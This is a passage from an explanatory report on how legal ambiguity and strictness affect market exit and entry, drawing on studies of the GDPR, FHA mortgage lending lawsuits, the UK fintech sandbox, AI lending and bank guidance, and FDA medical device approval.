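The website study offers little evidence that small vendors left the market, let alone that careful ones did. Hardly any vendors withdrew, and the largest to leave the EU completely had appeared on only 101 sites. Vendors that disappeared during 2018 accounted for 2 percent of all links, and new vendors added about as many. Small vendors lost business because websites dropped them, which can happen even to vendors willing to bear the legal risk themselves.

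Neither Johnson and colleagues nor Janßen and colleagues recorded how careful firms were before the GDPR, so the closest substitute is the number of sensitive permissions an app requested, such as access to a user's contacts or location. Of the apps that requested at least one, 29.7 percent left the Play Store within a quarter of the GDPR taking effect, compared with 15.6 percent of those that requested none. If requesting fewer permissions is a sign of care, careless apps left at nearly twice the rate of careful ones, the opposite of what we would expect from the argument about ambiguity. A strict privacy law is meant to have this effect, but Google was also removing apps that used sensitive data without a privacy policy, so the GDPR may not explain the whole difference.

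Irish and Dutch regulators maintained that websites broke the law if they set cookies before a visitor had agreed to them, but the practice was still widespread in 2019. The use of vendors with such cookies fell at the deadline and then rose again. A site that followed the cautious reading would have given up advertising revenue that its less scrupulous rivals kept earning, more because of weak enforcement than unclear wording. This does not seem to have driven many publishers out of business. Johnson and colleagues cite a study by Lefrere and others, who found that online publishers cut their vendors after the GDPR but did not produce less content.

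### Privacy gains and new business

The GDPR achieved part of its purpose. European visitors to websites encountered fewer vendors for at least some months. On many foreign sites, they encountered far fewer than American visitors did. Apps also became less intrusive. About half of those that entered the Play Store before the GDPR requested a sensitive permission, compared with about 44 percent of those that entered afterwards. Janßen and colleagues estimate a drop of 6.5 percentage points, or 2.3 after accounting for an earlier downward trend. Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen mention research that links some privacy laws to small gains in consumer trust.

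The GDPR also increased demand for privacy compliance vendors, such as companies that manage consent requests. The number of these vendors per site more than doubled by the end of 2018, though from only about one for every 60 sites. This market became more concentrated too, as the two largest vendors' share grew from 83 to 92 percent.

Elsewhere, the GDPR's effects were small or brief. Vendor use recovered, and Johnson and colleagues cite Zhuo and others' finding that the regulation did not affect how internet networks connect with one another. The case for a lasting shift towards large firms is strongest in online advertising, where personal data matter most and regulators paid the closest attention.

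### Proposed changes to the GDPR

The Digital Omnibus, which the European Commission proposed in November 2025, would amend the GDPR and other digital laws and settle some of the old questions. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) puts the promised savings at €5 billion by 2029. The same effort to simplify EU rules has delayed duties under the AI Act.

The most disputed proposal concerned the definition of personal data. The Commission wanted to establish that data are not necessarily personal merely because they could be used to identify someone. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states rejected this, and that the EU's data protection supervisor warned it would significantly narrow the concept. The proposal shows how easily clarifying a law can change its substance, since it might have helped firms tell which data the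 law covered but would also have made the law cover less.

The member states agreed on their own version on 21 October 2026, which the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced. It keeps the existing definition of personal data. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) summarises the points it would clarify:

- when a person counts as identifiable, and what pseudonymisation (making data harder to link back to an individual) involves
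- how an organisation may respond to unfounded or excessive requests
- what counts as scientific research
- when a site may set cookies without consent, for example to provide a service, measure its audience or keep a device secure

White adds that the text would clarify AI developers' lawful ground for using personal data in training. It would also allow some use of sensitive data, subject to safeguards.

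Several of these changes would make the rules both clearer and less strict. An exemption for audience measurement would settle a question that troubled websites in 2018, when they dropped a tenth of their audience-measurement vendors, and it would also remove the need to ask users for consent. If small vendors then recovered, researchers would again struggle to tell whether the clearer rules or the looser ones had helped them. The wording on pseudonymisation would be closer to a pure clarification, and it could save a small firm the cost of a legal opinion. Permission to train AI on personal data would probably most benefit companies that already hold a lot of it.

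Critics doubt that the package would make the law much clearer. In *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security* (September 2026), Berjon finds that only a few of the Commission's provisions simplify the rules or make them more reliable, and that a larger number would work against the Commission's own aims. In *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*, Stan (2026) reports that companies complain the wider simplification drive is slow, costly and complicated, while digital rights groups object that it goes too far.

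None of the GDPR changes is law yet. The member states and the European Parliament can begin negotiating only when Parliament has agreed on its own position. According to Ströbele Romero's *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (2026), Parliament's political camps were still far apart in early October. The privacy group noyb analysed more than 1,000 proposed amendments for its *Ranking* (2026) of Parliament's members. In mid-November, the page *Digitaler Omnibus* on the German news site netzpolitik.org still described the changes as planned. Until the two sides agree, a firm that wants to train a model on Europeans' data has to consider both the present law and several possible replacements, which gives it a new reason to wait.

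## Financial regulation: mortgage lenders and firms given permission to test

The GDPR studies could not measure how careful firms had been before the law took effect. This is easier to measure in American mortgage lending, because a national register records loan officers' past misconduct. Contrary to the usual prediction about size, legal risk in the 2010s drove the largest and best-funded banks out of a government-insured part of the mortgage market, and mostly smaller companies replaced them. Elsewhere in finance, regulators have tried to reduce uncertainty one firm at a time, by letting chosen start-ups test products under supervision or by promising not to act against a particular AI lender.

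### How a fraud law came to cover mortgage errors

The Federal Housing Administration (FHA) insures home loans, mainly for first-time and lower-income buyers. A buyer can put down as little as 3.5 percent of the price, and the FHA covers the lender's loss if the buyer defaults. Approved lenders decide for themselves whether a loan qualifies. In return, they certify, for each loan and once a year, that they have followed the rules of the FHA and its parent, the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD).

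Defaults after the 2008 financial crisis drained the FHA's insurance fund, and the Department of Justice began suing lenders under the False Claims Act, an 1863 law against fraudulent military suppliers. The Act lets the government recover three times its loss, plus $5,000 to $10,000 for each false claim. The department argued that any breach of HUD's rules in connection with an insurance claim made the claim false. *Government Litigation Risk and the Decline in Low-Income Mortgage Lending* (Frame, Gerardi and colleagues, 2025) traces the lawsuits to a case against Deutsche Bank. HUD examined 21 of the bank's loans and found defects, and in 2012 the bank settled for over $200 million. In all, 31 lenders paid more than $5 billion.

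Lenders complained that they could not tell which errors would count as material, and that the government calculated their total liability from the error rate in a small sample of loans. These two problems compound each other, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a lender has filed 10,000 insurance claims, each of which cost the FHA $100,000. Inspectors check 100 of them and find errors in ten. If all ten errors count, the government assumes that 1,000 claims were false, and triple damages come to $300 million. If only four are serious enough to count, damages come to $120 million, so disagreement about six loan files changes the penalty by $180 million.

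Jim Parrott and Laurie Goodman of the Urban Institute, a Washington think tank, thought the enforcement itself confused lenders. According to Swanson, in *Many Larger Lenders Cut Back on FHA Lending*, they said this was because lenders had not faced such actions before and the government did not apply the rules consistently or predictably.

The Act had caused less concern when the violations were obvious. The government had settled two FHA cases in 2008. One involved 58 loans that the lender submitted for insurance after the normal deadline, when payments were more than 30 days overdue. HUD's rules clearly required loans submitted late to be current on payments. The other case involved a fraud ring that included loan officers later convicted of federal crimes. Frame and colleagues doubt that either case worried other lenders much, because the facts were so unusual and the sums were small.

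### Which lenders left

Frame and colleagues used records from more than 9,000 lenders to compare the top 5 percent of FHA lenders with the rest, before and after 2012. Nearly all the settlements involved lenders in that top group. The largest banks cut their FHA lending for home purchases by more than 75 percent. The largest nonbanks, which are mortgage companies that do not take deposits, did not cut theirs substantially.

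| Group of lenders | Share of FHA home-purchase loans, 2011 | Share, 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Large banks that the government pursued | over 30% | under 5% |
| Other large banks | about 7% | about 2% |
| Smaller banks | about 17% | about 17% |
| Large nonbanks that the government pursued | about 10% | about 10% |
| Other large nonbanks | about 16% | about 16% |
| Smaller nonbanks | about 23% | just under 50% |

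Frame and colleagues compared the same lenders' FHA loans with their conventional mortgages, which carry no government insurance, to test whether pressure from the many new rules after the crisis was making banks retreat from mortgages in general. Large banks' share of FHA lending fell rapidly once the settlements began, whereas their share of conventional lending declined gradually throughout the period.

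Other lenders replaced only about 60 percent of the FHA lending that large banks gave up. FHA lending fell by about 20 percent in a county where large banks had made all the FHA loans, relative to a county where they had made none. By the same comparison, the share of all mortgages that went to low-income households fell by 1.2 percentage points, or about a tenth of its average level. Rural and underserved counties, which have few lenders, lost the most.

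JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America may also have contributed when they abruptly stopped buying and pooling loans made by smaller lenders. Benson, Kim and Pence (2023), in *Bank Aggregator Exit, Credit Supply, and Borrower Outcomes in the Mortgage Industry*, find that this drew nonbanks into the market. The two banks' exit does not seem to explain the retreat of the large banks themselves, because Frame and colleagues get similar results when they leave out both companies.

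### Why firms with more to lose left first

JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, told shareholders that the bank's $614 million settlement had "wiped out a decade of FHA profitability". By that account, FHA loans earned the bank only about $60 million a year. A one-in-ten chance each year of another such settlement would have cancelled the expected profit. The bank could easily afford to pay, but it had little reason to keep taking the risk when the rest of its business was so much larger.

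A company that only makes mortgages, by contrast, gives up a large part of its income if it leaves the FHA market. It may also be close to judgment-proof in Shavell's sense. Parrott and Goodman observed that the lenders that cut back were often large and well capitalised, while newer lenders were often less so.

Smaller nonbanks may have grown simply because nobody was suing them, but this can't explain why large nonbanks stayed, since the government pursued several of them too. Inside Mortgage Finance's *Latest FCA Settlements Indicate Closer DOJ Scrutiny of Nonbanks* (2015) reported a $70 million settlement with Franklin American Mortgage. Inside Mortgage Finance's *FCA is altering the FHA landscape as banks flee, nonbanks jump in* quotes a lawyer who warned nonbanks that they were taking on the same risk as the banks that had left, but the nonbanks kept their market share.

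Smaller banks, which were seldom targets, also kept their FHA business. The lenders that left therefore had both a serious risk of being sued and other valuable business to protect. Both conditions were more common among large banks, whereas fixed compliance costs would have been expected to drive out smaller lenders. The exit probably made the FHA market less concentrated, because the business moved from a few large banks to many smaller companies.

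### Whether the new lenders were less careful

Frame and colleagues find no sign that the lawsuits made FHA lending safer, as they were meant to. After 2012, borrowers' credit scores and debt-to-income ratios did not change significantly in the counties that relied most on large banks, compared with other counties. The share of new loans that fell into serious arrears within one, two or three years did not change significantly either. From 2004 to 2010, before the lawsuits, the lenders that the government pursued had slightly lower early default rates than other lenders, although a low default rate does not rule out fraud.

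Frame and colleagues found a different result using the register of loan officers, which lists court cases, regulatory penalties and other disciplinary actions. They estimated how likely an FHA borrower in each county was to deal with an officer who had such a record. The likelihood rose with large banks' former share in the county, and a typical difference in that share between counties raised it by about a tenth of its average level.

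The result holds when counting only misconduct already on record in 2012. This matters for the argument about careful firms because it means lending moved to companies that already employed more people with a record of misconduct. The result is not simply due to officers behaving worse after they changed employers or gained customers.

But the effect is small in absolute terms. A tenth of the average is about 2.5 officers in 10,000, and the records include minor offences such as failing to complete required training. The default rates also suggest that the change did little harm to borrowers or the FHA. All FHA lenders follow the same underwriting rules, which may have limited the damage a less careful lender could do. The evidence supports a modest version of the claim that careful firms leave first, though the careful firms here were also the large ones.

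### Regulation, technology and the growth of nonbanks

Nonbanks' share of new loans across the whole mortgage market nearly doubled between 2007 and 2015. In *Fintech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Rise of Shadow Banks*, Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2018) use a model of mortgage lending to attribute about 60 percent of this growth to regulation and about 30 percent to technology, such as online applications. Their estimates in an earlier version (2017) were 55 and 35 percent, so the split depends somewhat on the model.

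The 60 percent is not an estimate of what ambiguity caused. Buchak and colleagues examined four burdens that fell more heavily on some banks than on others:

- higher capital requirements
- the treatment of mortgage servicing rights, which are rights to collect borrowers' payments for a fee
- lawsuits over mortgages
- the closure of one federal supervisor, which moved its banks to another

Capital requirements can be strict without being vague. Only the lawsuits clearly involved uncertainty about what the law required, and they also carried very large penalties. Technology also affects the comparison because it can attract customers to new firms regardless of the law. Buchak and colleagues find that online lenders charged 0.14 to 0.16 percentage points more interest and appeared to offer a better product, so some borrowers chose them for convenience rather than because banks had turned them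 away.

The FHA lawsuits are also hard to classify. If the Justice Department was right that any breach made a claim false, the rule was clear but extremely strict, and a bank making tens of thousands of loans could hardly expect to comply. If only material errors counted, the rule was unclear, and a careful bank could not be sure of avoiding a penalty however much it spent on checks. Either reading explains why a bank would leave. Ambiguity is a plausible part of the cause because firms facing very large penalties under a clear and achievable rule would normally comply and stay.

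In 2019 the Justice Department and HUD tried to settle the question with a memorandum under which HUD would enforce FHA requirements mainly through its own administrative proceedings instead of the False Claims Act. The Urban Institute had argued for clearer liability as a way to bring lenders back. HousingWire's *Urban Institute to FHA* explains that officials' promise of restraint was not enough because lenders still did not know what penalties, if any, they would face.

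Comparing lending before and after the memorandum would not isolate the effect of ambiguity, because the memorandum made the rule less severe as well as clearer. Moving cases out of the False Claims Act also spares lenders the triple damages. Frame and colleagues' lending data end in 2017, before the change. Even if large banks did not return afterwards, clarity might still matter to them, since they might doubt that a later administration would keep to the agreement.

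### Britain's regulatory sandbox

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) announced the first regulatory sandbox in 2015 and admitted its first group of firms in November 2016. By April 2019 it had accepted 118 firms in five groups. A successful applicant gets a restricted licence to test its product on a limited number of customers for six months. An FCA case officer helps design the test, points out the rules that apply and guides the firm through the paperwork for full authorisation.

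*Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020), the first study of the sandbox's effects, examined whether admission helped financial technology start-ups raise money. Three of the four economists who wrote it work at the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own. Comparing admitted firms with ordinary start-ups would be misleading, because the FCA picks promising firms. Cornelli and colleagues therefore used the staggered entry dates to compare 56 firms before and after admission with firms that had yet to enter. They then repeated the analysis with 158 similar firms that never entered.

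Admission increased the capital firms raised by about 15 percent, or $700,000 for an average deal. It also increased their chance of raising money in any given quarter by 3.1 percentage points, against an average of 6.1 percent. The second result is easier to interpret because firms raised nothing in most quarters, and with so many zeros in the data, the estimated percentage change in the amount depends partly on the unit of measurement. In the version published four years later, *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (2024), Cornelli and colleagues also report that sandbox firms were more likely to survive and obtained more patents.

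The benefits went mainly to the firms that legal uncertainty would be expected to hurt most. Start-ups under five years old gained much more than older ones, and small firms gained while affiliates of large listed companies did not. Firms whose chief executive had a background in law or finance gained less than others, presumably because they needed the case officer's advice less. This last finding is the best evidence that the sandbox worked partly by explaining the rules.

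But much of the benefit may have come from the regulator's apparent endorsement. The effect appeared in the first quarter after entry, before the six-month test ended, and faded after about two years. New investors and American investors, who knew least about the firms, became more common. Cornelli and colleagues conclude that admission acts as a certificate of quality. An investor who backs a start-up because the FCA selected it may know no more about the law than before, and a firm outside the sandbox could have an equally lawful product but no certificate.

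### Whether the sandbox favours firms that can win a place

The selection criteria favour firms that can present a persuasive case. An applicant must offer a genuine innovation that benefits British consumers, have a well-developed plan for testing it, and show a need for the regulator's support. Critics quoted by Cornelli and colleagues fear that selecting firms puts those rejected at a disadvantage, or that the regulator becomes a gatekeeper and slows innovation. Other regulated firms help fund the scheme through the FCA's levies, so they partly pay for advice that a competitor receives.

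Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022), in *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*, give the objection some empirical support. They matched young sandbox firms with start-ups founded in the same industry and year. The sandbox firms had about 22 employees on average, twice as many as the others, and were more likely to raise money. But they did no better after admission than before it. They raised money in 19.6 percent of quarters before entry and 16.2 percent afterwards, a difference that is not statistically significant. On this evidence, the FCA chose stronger firms but did not make them grow faster.

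Hellmann and colleagues suggest that their results differ from those of Cornelli and colleagues partly because the two studies adjust differently for firms' characteristics. Their fundraising comparison includes only 38 sandbox firms, too few to rule out a moderate benefit. The disagreement makes the 15 percent figure less certain, though both teams agree that admission is far from random.

The same research also contains the best reply to the critics, which is that certainty granted to one firm may spread to others. When a firm entered the sandbox, more start-ups appeared in its industry two to three quarters later, and more firms outside the sandbox raised money after a year. Hellmann and colleagues suggest that competitors can copy a solution the regulator has already accepted. For example, Britain's first regulated equity crowdfunding platform agreed with the FCA that investors could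 certify themselves after short online tutorials and quizzes. Later platforms could expect the regulator to accept the same method. However, the FCA may also have admitted firms from industries that were about to grow anyway.

How far it spreads depends on what the regulator publishes. A competitor can copy a quiz it sees on a website, but not confidential advice about an algorithm. Cornelli and colleagues recommend that regulators publish what they learn in sandboxes, partly to make competition fairer. Publishing these lessons would matter for the AI schemes the FCA has opened since 2025, a "Supercharged Sandbox" for early experiments and "AI Live Testing" for systems closer to use. The two British studies cover firms admitted by 2019, so their results may not apply to these schemes, especially if established banks take many of the places.

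### A no-action letter for an AI lender

Upstart, an American company, supplies banks with an AI model that assesses applicants for personal loans and prices the loans. The model uses information beyond the usual credit history. A variable that predicts repayment may also be closely related to race or sex, and a lender can't always tell in advance whether regulators will consider its use discriminatory.

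In September 2017 the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) gave Upstart a no-action letter. Such letters were meant for products that offered consumers a substantial benefit but whose legal position was very uncertain, according to PYMNTS's *CFPB Issues No-Action Letter To Upstart Network*. Upstart's letter lasted three years and required the company to report regularly on its lending and compliance. A second followed in November 2020. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB issues order terminating Upstart no-action letter* (2022), the bureau promised not to act against Upstart for discrimination under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, or under its powers against unfair, deceptive or abusive practices.

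This protection was valuable to Upstart, whose business was growing. In 2021 its partner banks made 1.3 million loans worth $11.8 billion. A competitor with a similar model but no letter had to bear the legal risk itself, and could not learn from Upstart's letter which variables were acceptable.

The protection applied to a model that the bureau had been able to examine, so Upstart had to report significant changes before making them. In April 2022, Upstart told the bureau that it wanted to add a large number of variables. The bureau wanted time to evaluate them, so Upstart asked it to terminate the letter. The termination, which the CFPB announced in June, freed the company to change its model without approval. *CFPB Terminates Upstart No-Action Letter on Request* (Manas, 2022) reports that Upstart cited both changing priorities at the bureau and the need to keep its risk models accurate.

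Upstart's decision suggests that certainty can be worth less to an AI company than the freedom to update its product. By then it had presumably gained a lot from the letter, including a reputation with banks and five years of experience under supervision. A new competitor deciding whether to enter the market would have neither. Upstart gave up its protection voluntarily, but a regulator can also withdraw it. In the same year the CFPB terminated a sandbox approval for Payactiv, which gives workers early access to their wages. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB terminates Payactiv sandbox approval order* (2022) notes that 96 organisations and individuals had objected to that approval, and advises similar companies to prepare for closer scrutiny.

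### Bank guidance on AI models

Most banks have no individual letter and rely on general guidance about model risk, the danger that a faulty or misused model leads to losses or bad decisions. For 15 years the main American guidance was a document that two federal regulators issued in 2011, which many banks applied to machine learning. The Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced it in April 2026. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) covers statistical models, including conventional AI, but excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that take actions as well as produce text) because they are new and changing quickly.

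The guidance is also much less demanding of small banks. The regulators expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and say they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. In 2025 the OCC had already clarified that community banks (small local banks) did not have to validate their models every year. But the guidance may still be relevant to a bank below that $30 billion threshold if its models are numerous or complex, or if its business goes beyond traditional community banking. A small bank that adopts a lot of AI may therefore be unsure whether the guidance is relevant to it.

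It is unclear how much this troubles small banks. Independent Banker's *Agencies issue revised model risk management guidance* (2026), from the community banks' trade association, emphasised that the guidance should be tailored to a bank's size and complexity. That describes a lighter burden for small banks, but it does not show whether they understand what to do about generative AI or have avoided it because they are unsure.

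For several months the federal regulators said little on that subject. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, wrote in June that regulators considered definitive guidance impractical at the current pace of change, but that banks still had to deal with the risks. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, argued in September that examiners could supervise these systems with their existing tools. Under either approach, a bank has to guess how an examiner will apply old principles to a new product, and a large bank has more specialists and more frequent contact with its supervisors to help it guess.

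The state regulators' umbrella group has since given examiners more direction. In September it published questions, document lists and risk tiers, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). State agencies supervise about 79 percent of American banks, so its guidance may matter more to small banks than the federal documents do.

The OCC followed on 4 November with a framework for "super intelligence", the US government's current term for AI. The OCC (2026) intends the framework mainly for generative and agentic systems. Examiners should judge a system by its potential consequences, how much authority the bank has given it and how closely people oversee it. A simple program that can start payments may need stricter controls than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners'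 Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) adds that examiners should adjust their work to a community bank's size, complexity and risk.

The framework formally creates no new expectations for banks, and the OCC does not expect them to assess themselves against it. A cautious bank will probably do so anyway, since its examiner may be using it, while a less cautious one can wait for the examiner to raise a problem. Publishing the examiners' questions lets a small bank prepare without hiring a former regulator to guess them, but the OCC plans to update the framework regularly, so the bank will have to keep checking for changes.

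## Medical devices: who goes first when approval rules are unwritten

American bank examiners received their questions about AI too recently for anyone to have measured the effect. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and medical devices in the United States, has a longer record of publishing guidance on particular products, often after approving several of them. A high-risk device needs FDA approval with or without such guidance, but the guidance gives its maker a much clearer idea of what evidence the reviewers want. Researchers can therefore come closer to separating the effect of ambiguity from that of strictness here than in almost any other market.

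### Why the first device arrives before the criteria

Congress put devices under the FDA's authority in 1976 and divided them into three classes by risk. Stethoscopes are in Class I, hearing aids in Class II, and pacemakers in Class III, the highest-risk class. The maker of a Class III device normally has to provide clinical evidence that the device is safe and effective. The FDA also gives each device a product code, which groups it with others of similar design and function. Drug-eluting stents, mesh tubes that hold an artery open and release medicine, have their own code.

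Stern (2017), in *Innovation under regulatory uncertainty*, measured what it costs a company to be first in a product code. Her doctoral thesis, *Essays in the Economics of Health Care* (2014), from which the study grew, explains why the first applicant usually finds no written criteria. Drugs enter the body in a handful of ways, and the FDA expects three phases of randomised trials for nearly every drug. Devices vary so much, from pacemakers to breast implants, that a general rule about trials broad enough to cover them all would be too vague for a company to follow. The law therefore accepts many kinds of study, as long as qualified experts could reasonably conclude from them that the device is safe and effective.

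A company with a new kind of device has to design its trial without knowing what the reviewers will accept, and the reviewers have not settled on criteria either. The FDA received its first application for a drug-eluting stent in 2002 but published its criteria only in 2008, after five companies had submitted stents and four had won approval. Stern also describes the extreme case of Acorn Cardiovascular, which made a device to shrink enlarged hearts. In 2002 the company believed it was close to approval, but the FDA recommended a much larger trial, which took three more years and cost $30 million.

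### What going first costs

Stern found that the first device of a new kind spends 34 percent (7.2 months) longer in the approval process than those that follow. Earlier research on drugs had instead found a slight advantage for the first applicant.

The thesis version covers 847 high-risk devices in 249 product codes, whose makers applied for approval between 1977 and 2007. Stern measured the delay by comparing the first device in each code with the first one whose maker applied after that approval and so could learn from it. She controlled for the medical specialty, the year, the company's experience with the FDA and any priority review. Almost all of the delay fell on the first device. When she left out the first entrants, order of entry no longer had a measurable effect.

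Stern estimates that a 7.2-month delay adds more than 7 percent to the total cost of bringing a high-risk device to market. The calculation uses a survey estimate of $94 million for that total and assumes that investors require a return of 11.5 percent a year. Tying up $94 million for that long at that rate costs about $6.7 million. This figure is too high in that it treats the whole sum as already spent when the delay begins, but it also leaves out the sales lost during the delay.

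Despite these costs, going first may still be better than waiting. In the thesis data, the first device in a code had the market to itself for an average of 3.8 years, so a company that waited to save seven months could give up far more than it gained. The delay matters most to a company that may run out of money before approval, such as a one-product start-up.

### Unfamiliar technology or missing criteria

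Stern concludes that approval times have little to do with technical novelty. Her evidence comes from how the FDA assigns product codes. The agency approved the first implantable defibrillator, which corrects dangerous heart rhythms with electrical pulses, in the 1980s. In the late 1990s it began giving some new models separate codes because of design changes, such as a second electrode. Reviewers knew the technology well by then, but the first device in each new code still took longer to approve.

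The thesis tests this more widely on eight groups of heart and circulatory devices, such as stents, pacemakers and replacement valves. Being first in a product code added about five to seven months, even after Stern accounted for whether the device was also the first in its group. Being first in the group added no measurable delay, but only eight devices were first in their group, and the margin of error on this estimate is about 11 months in either direction. The test is good evidence that a new code causes delay even when the technology is familiar, but much weaker evidence that unfamiliar technology causes none.

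### What happened when the FDA published guidance

Stern tests the effect of ambiguity more directly by comparing approvals before and after the FDA published objective criteria for a type of device. The published study finds that such guidance meaningfully reduces approval times. Stern's thesis examines four guidance documents from 2008 to 2010, on drug-eluting stents, other stents, heart valves and catheters that destroy small areas of heart tissue. Average approval times fell after each one, by just under three months for heart valves and more than six months for drug-eluting stents. These figures are not adjusted for other differences.

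The thesis comparison includes 64 approvals, only 15 of which came after the guidance. The FDA also tends to write guidance once it has learned how to judge a device, so its reviewers would probably have become faster anyway. And guidance can change what the FDA requires as well as explain it. If reviewers had asked some companies for one year of patient follow-up and others for two, guidance setting the requirement at one year would make it clearer, but also less strict for some applicants.

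Stern's data also include only approved devices, so they omit any that a company abandoned because it could not tell what the FDA wanted. Abandonment is the response that matters most for who stays in a market. Stern measures approval time from the date a company submits its application, which excludes time lost earlier in designing a trial around unknown criteria. Both omissions suggest that the 7.2-month figure understates the burden of unwritten rules.

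### Small firms and the first place in line

Stern found that small firms are less likely to be first in a new device market, and considers this consistent with delay costing more for firms that are short of money. FDAnews' *Regulatory Uncertainty Slows Approvals of Novel Devices* (2015), citing a draft of the study, reported that small companies made up 7 to 17 percent of first entrants in devices, compared with 36 to 55 percent in pharmaceuticals. We would expect this contrast if written criteria helped small firms go first, but the two industries differ in many other ways. Large device makers also have bigger research budgets, and small inventors may sell them promising designs before seeking approval.

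A small company that lets a larger one go first can still enter the market second, with a shorter approval and a precedent to follow, and it doesn't have to fund the application that clarified the requirements. But it then has to meet expectations that the FDA formed while reviewing the larger company's device. If large companies usually go first, they have more influence over what counts as adequate evidence.

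Stern did not measure how careful the companies were, so we can't tell from her findings whether careful firms hold back more than careless ones. Her findings also cover device makers, not hospitals, which decide whether to use a device only after it is approved, when most of the regulatory uncertainty is gone.

### Relaxing the rules instead of explaining them

*Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) studies what happens when the FDA moves a type of device to a lower class, which mainly makes the rules less strict. In a survey of mostly young companies, the average reported cost of meeting FDA requirements was $75 million for a Class III device and $24 million for a Class II device. The maker of a Class II device usually has to show only that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Most Class I devices need only a registration.

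Rogers compared the reclassified devices with similar devices that stayed in their class, devices that the FDA reclassified later, and devices that treat related conditions. The table gives his main results.

| Outcome | From Class III to Class II | From Class II to Class I |
|---|---|---|
| Patent filings | At least doubled | Up 62%, but not statistically significant in his preferred comparison |
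| Companies new to the FDA or to patenting in the field | Up 600% in FDA applications | Up 72% |
| Serious adverse events | Small increase, not statistically significant | Significant decrease |

The 600 percent increase starts from a very low base. The average device type attracted one new company per decade before reclassification and about seven per decade afterwards. The FDA moved only 12 device types from Class III to Class II on its own initiative, so a few successful products could affect the averages. Still, Rogers found no sign that the reclassified devices were already outpacing the others before the change, and the FDA's decisions were hard for companies to predict.

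In Rogers's study, the largest increases in innovation after devices moved from Class III to Class II came from smaller firms and firms with little FDA experience. Strict rules therefore deter small firms too, so their lower share among the pioneers in Stern's data doesn't by itself prove that ambiguity deters them. Rogers's study doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of strictness either. It may be easier to know what "equivalent to this existing device" means than what evidence will satisfy reviewers of a Class III device, so the move to Class II may also have reduced ambiguity. Rogers infers from the advantage of experienced firms that knowledge of how to deal with the FDA does not spread freely. Experience would matter less if the published rules made every requirement clear.

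### Whether the devices became less safe

Rogers tested whether the influx of inexperienced companies made devices more dangerous by counting deaths, hospitalisations and life-threatening events in the FDA's database of incident reports. He found no significant change after devices moved from Class III to Class II. Fiedler, in *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”*, described an earlier draft's results for these moves as mixed in direction and somewhat noisy, so moderate harm is still possible. Serious events became less frequent after devices moved from Class II to Class I.

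Rogers attributes the improvement partly to lawsuits. In the 1990s, a company sued by injured patients could defend itself by showing that it had complied with Class II requirements. It lost this defence when its device moved to Class I, which gave it a new reason to prevent injuries. In a later round of reclassification, after courts had already weakened the defence, safety did not change. The improvement was also concentrated among larger companies, which is consistent with Shavell's account of judgment-proof firms.

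This is some of the better evidence that a firm's assets affect how careful it is. The small companies that gained most from lighter rules were not the ones that made devices safer, although Rogers did not find that they made them more dangerous. Relaxing the rules did not compromise safety once a type of device was mature and its ways of failing were known, but it could raise risk while companies were still learning how a device might fail. Many AI products are closer to the second situation. The FDA chose devices with good safety records for reclassification, so the findings may not hold for other devices.

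### When medical software counts as a device

Suppliers of medical AI face an earlier question than what evidence the FDA wants, which is whether their software is a device at all. If it is not, they can sell it without going to the FDA. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) traces the present line to the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016, in which Congress excluded some software that helps health professionals make decisions. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) sets out the test, which has four conditions:

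- The software does not process or analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and sensors.
- It displays or analyses medical information.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
- The professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation, and so does not have to rely mainly on the software.

The last condition is especially hard to apply to AI. Suppose a model uses a patient's records to estimate the risk of a dangerous infection. The doctor can see the same records, and perhaps a list of the factors that raised the estimate, but not how the model used thousands of past cases to weigh those factors. It is debatable whether seeing this much counts as reviewing the basis for the recommendation.

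The FDA issued its first final guidance on the test in 2022. According to Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026), critics, including the chairman of the Senate health committee, argued that the FDA had added conditions with no clear basis in the statute. One dispute was over software that gives a single recommendation instead of a list of options, which the FDA had treated as a device.

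The FDA revised that guidance on 6 January 2026. It now says it does not intend to enforce its device rules against software that gives one recommendation, provided that only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Lawyers describe the revision differently. Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) presents it mainly as a clarification that leaves the framework intact, while McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026) emphasises that companies can now sell more products without FDA review. Both descriptions are fair, so a surge of new products would not show whether clearer rules or more lenient ones had caused it.

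The FDA commissioner, Martin Makary, said the aim of the guidance was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation" in AI. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, point out that the guidance does not mention AI. They also find it unusual that the FDA made more than minor changes without asking for public comment. A small supplier without a lawyer in Washington had no formal chance to say which parts it found unclear.

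Some of the new freedom depends on the FDA's restraint. In a companion policy on wellness products, the FDA said it would not focus its oversight on certain products that measure blood pressure, blood glucose or oxygen levels (National Law Review, 2026). A later commissioner could change that policy. The FDA also withdrew a 2017 guidance document on the clinical evaluation of medical software on 7 January, according to Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026). Companies that had planned their studies around it now have one less source to follow.

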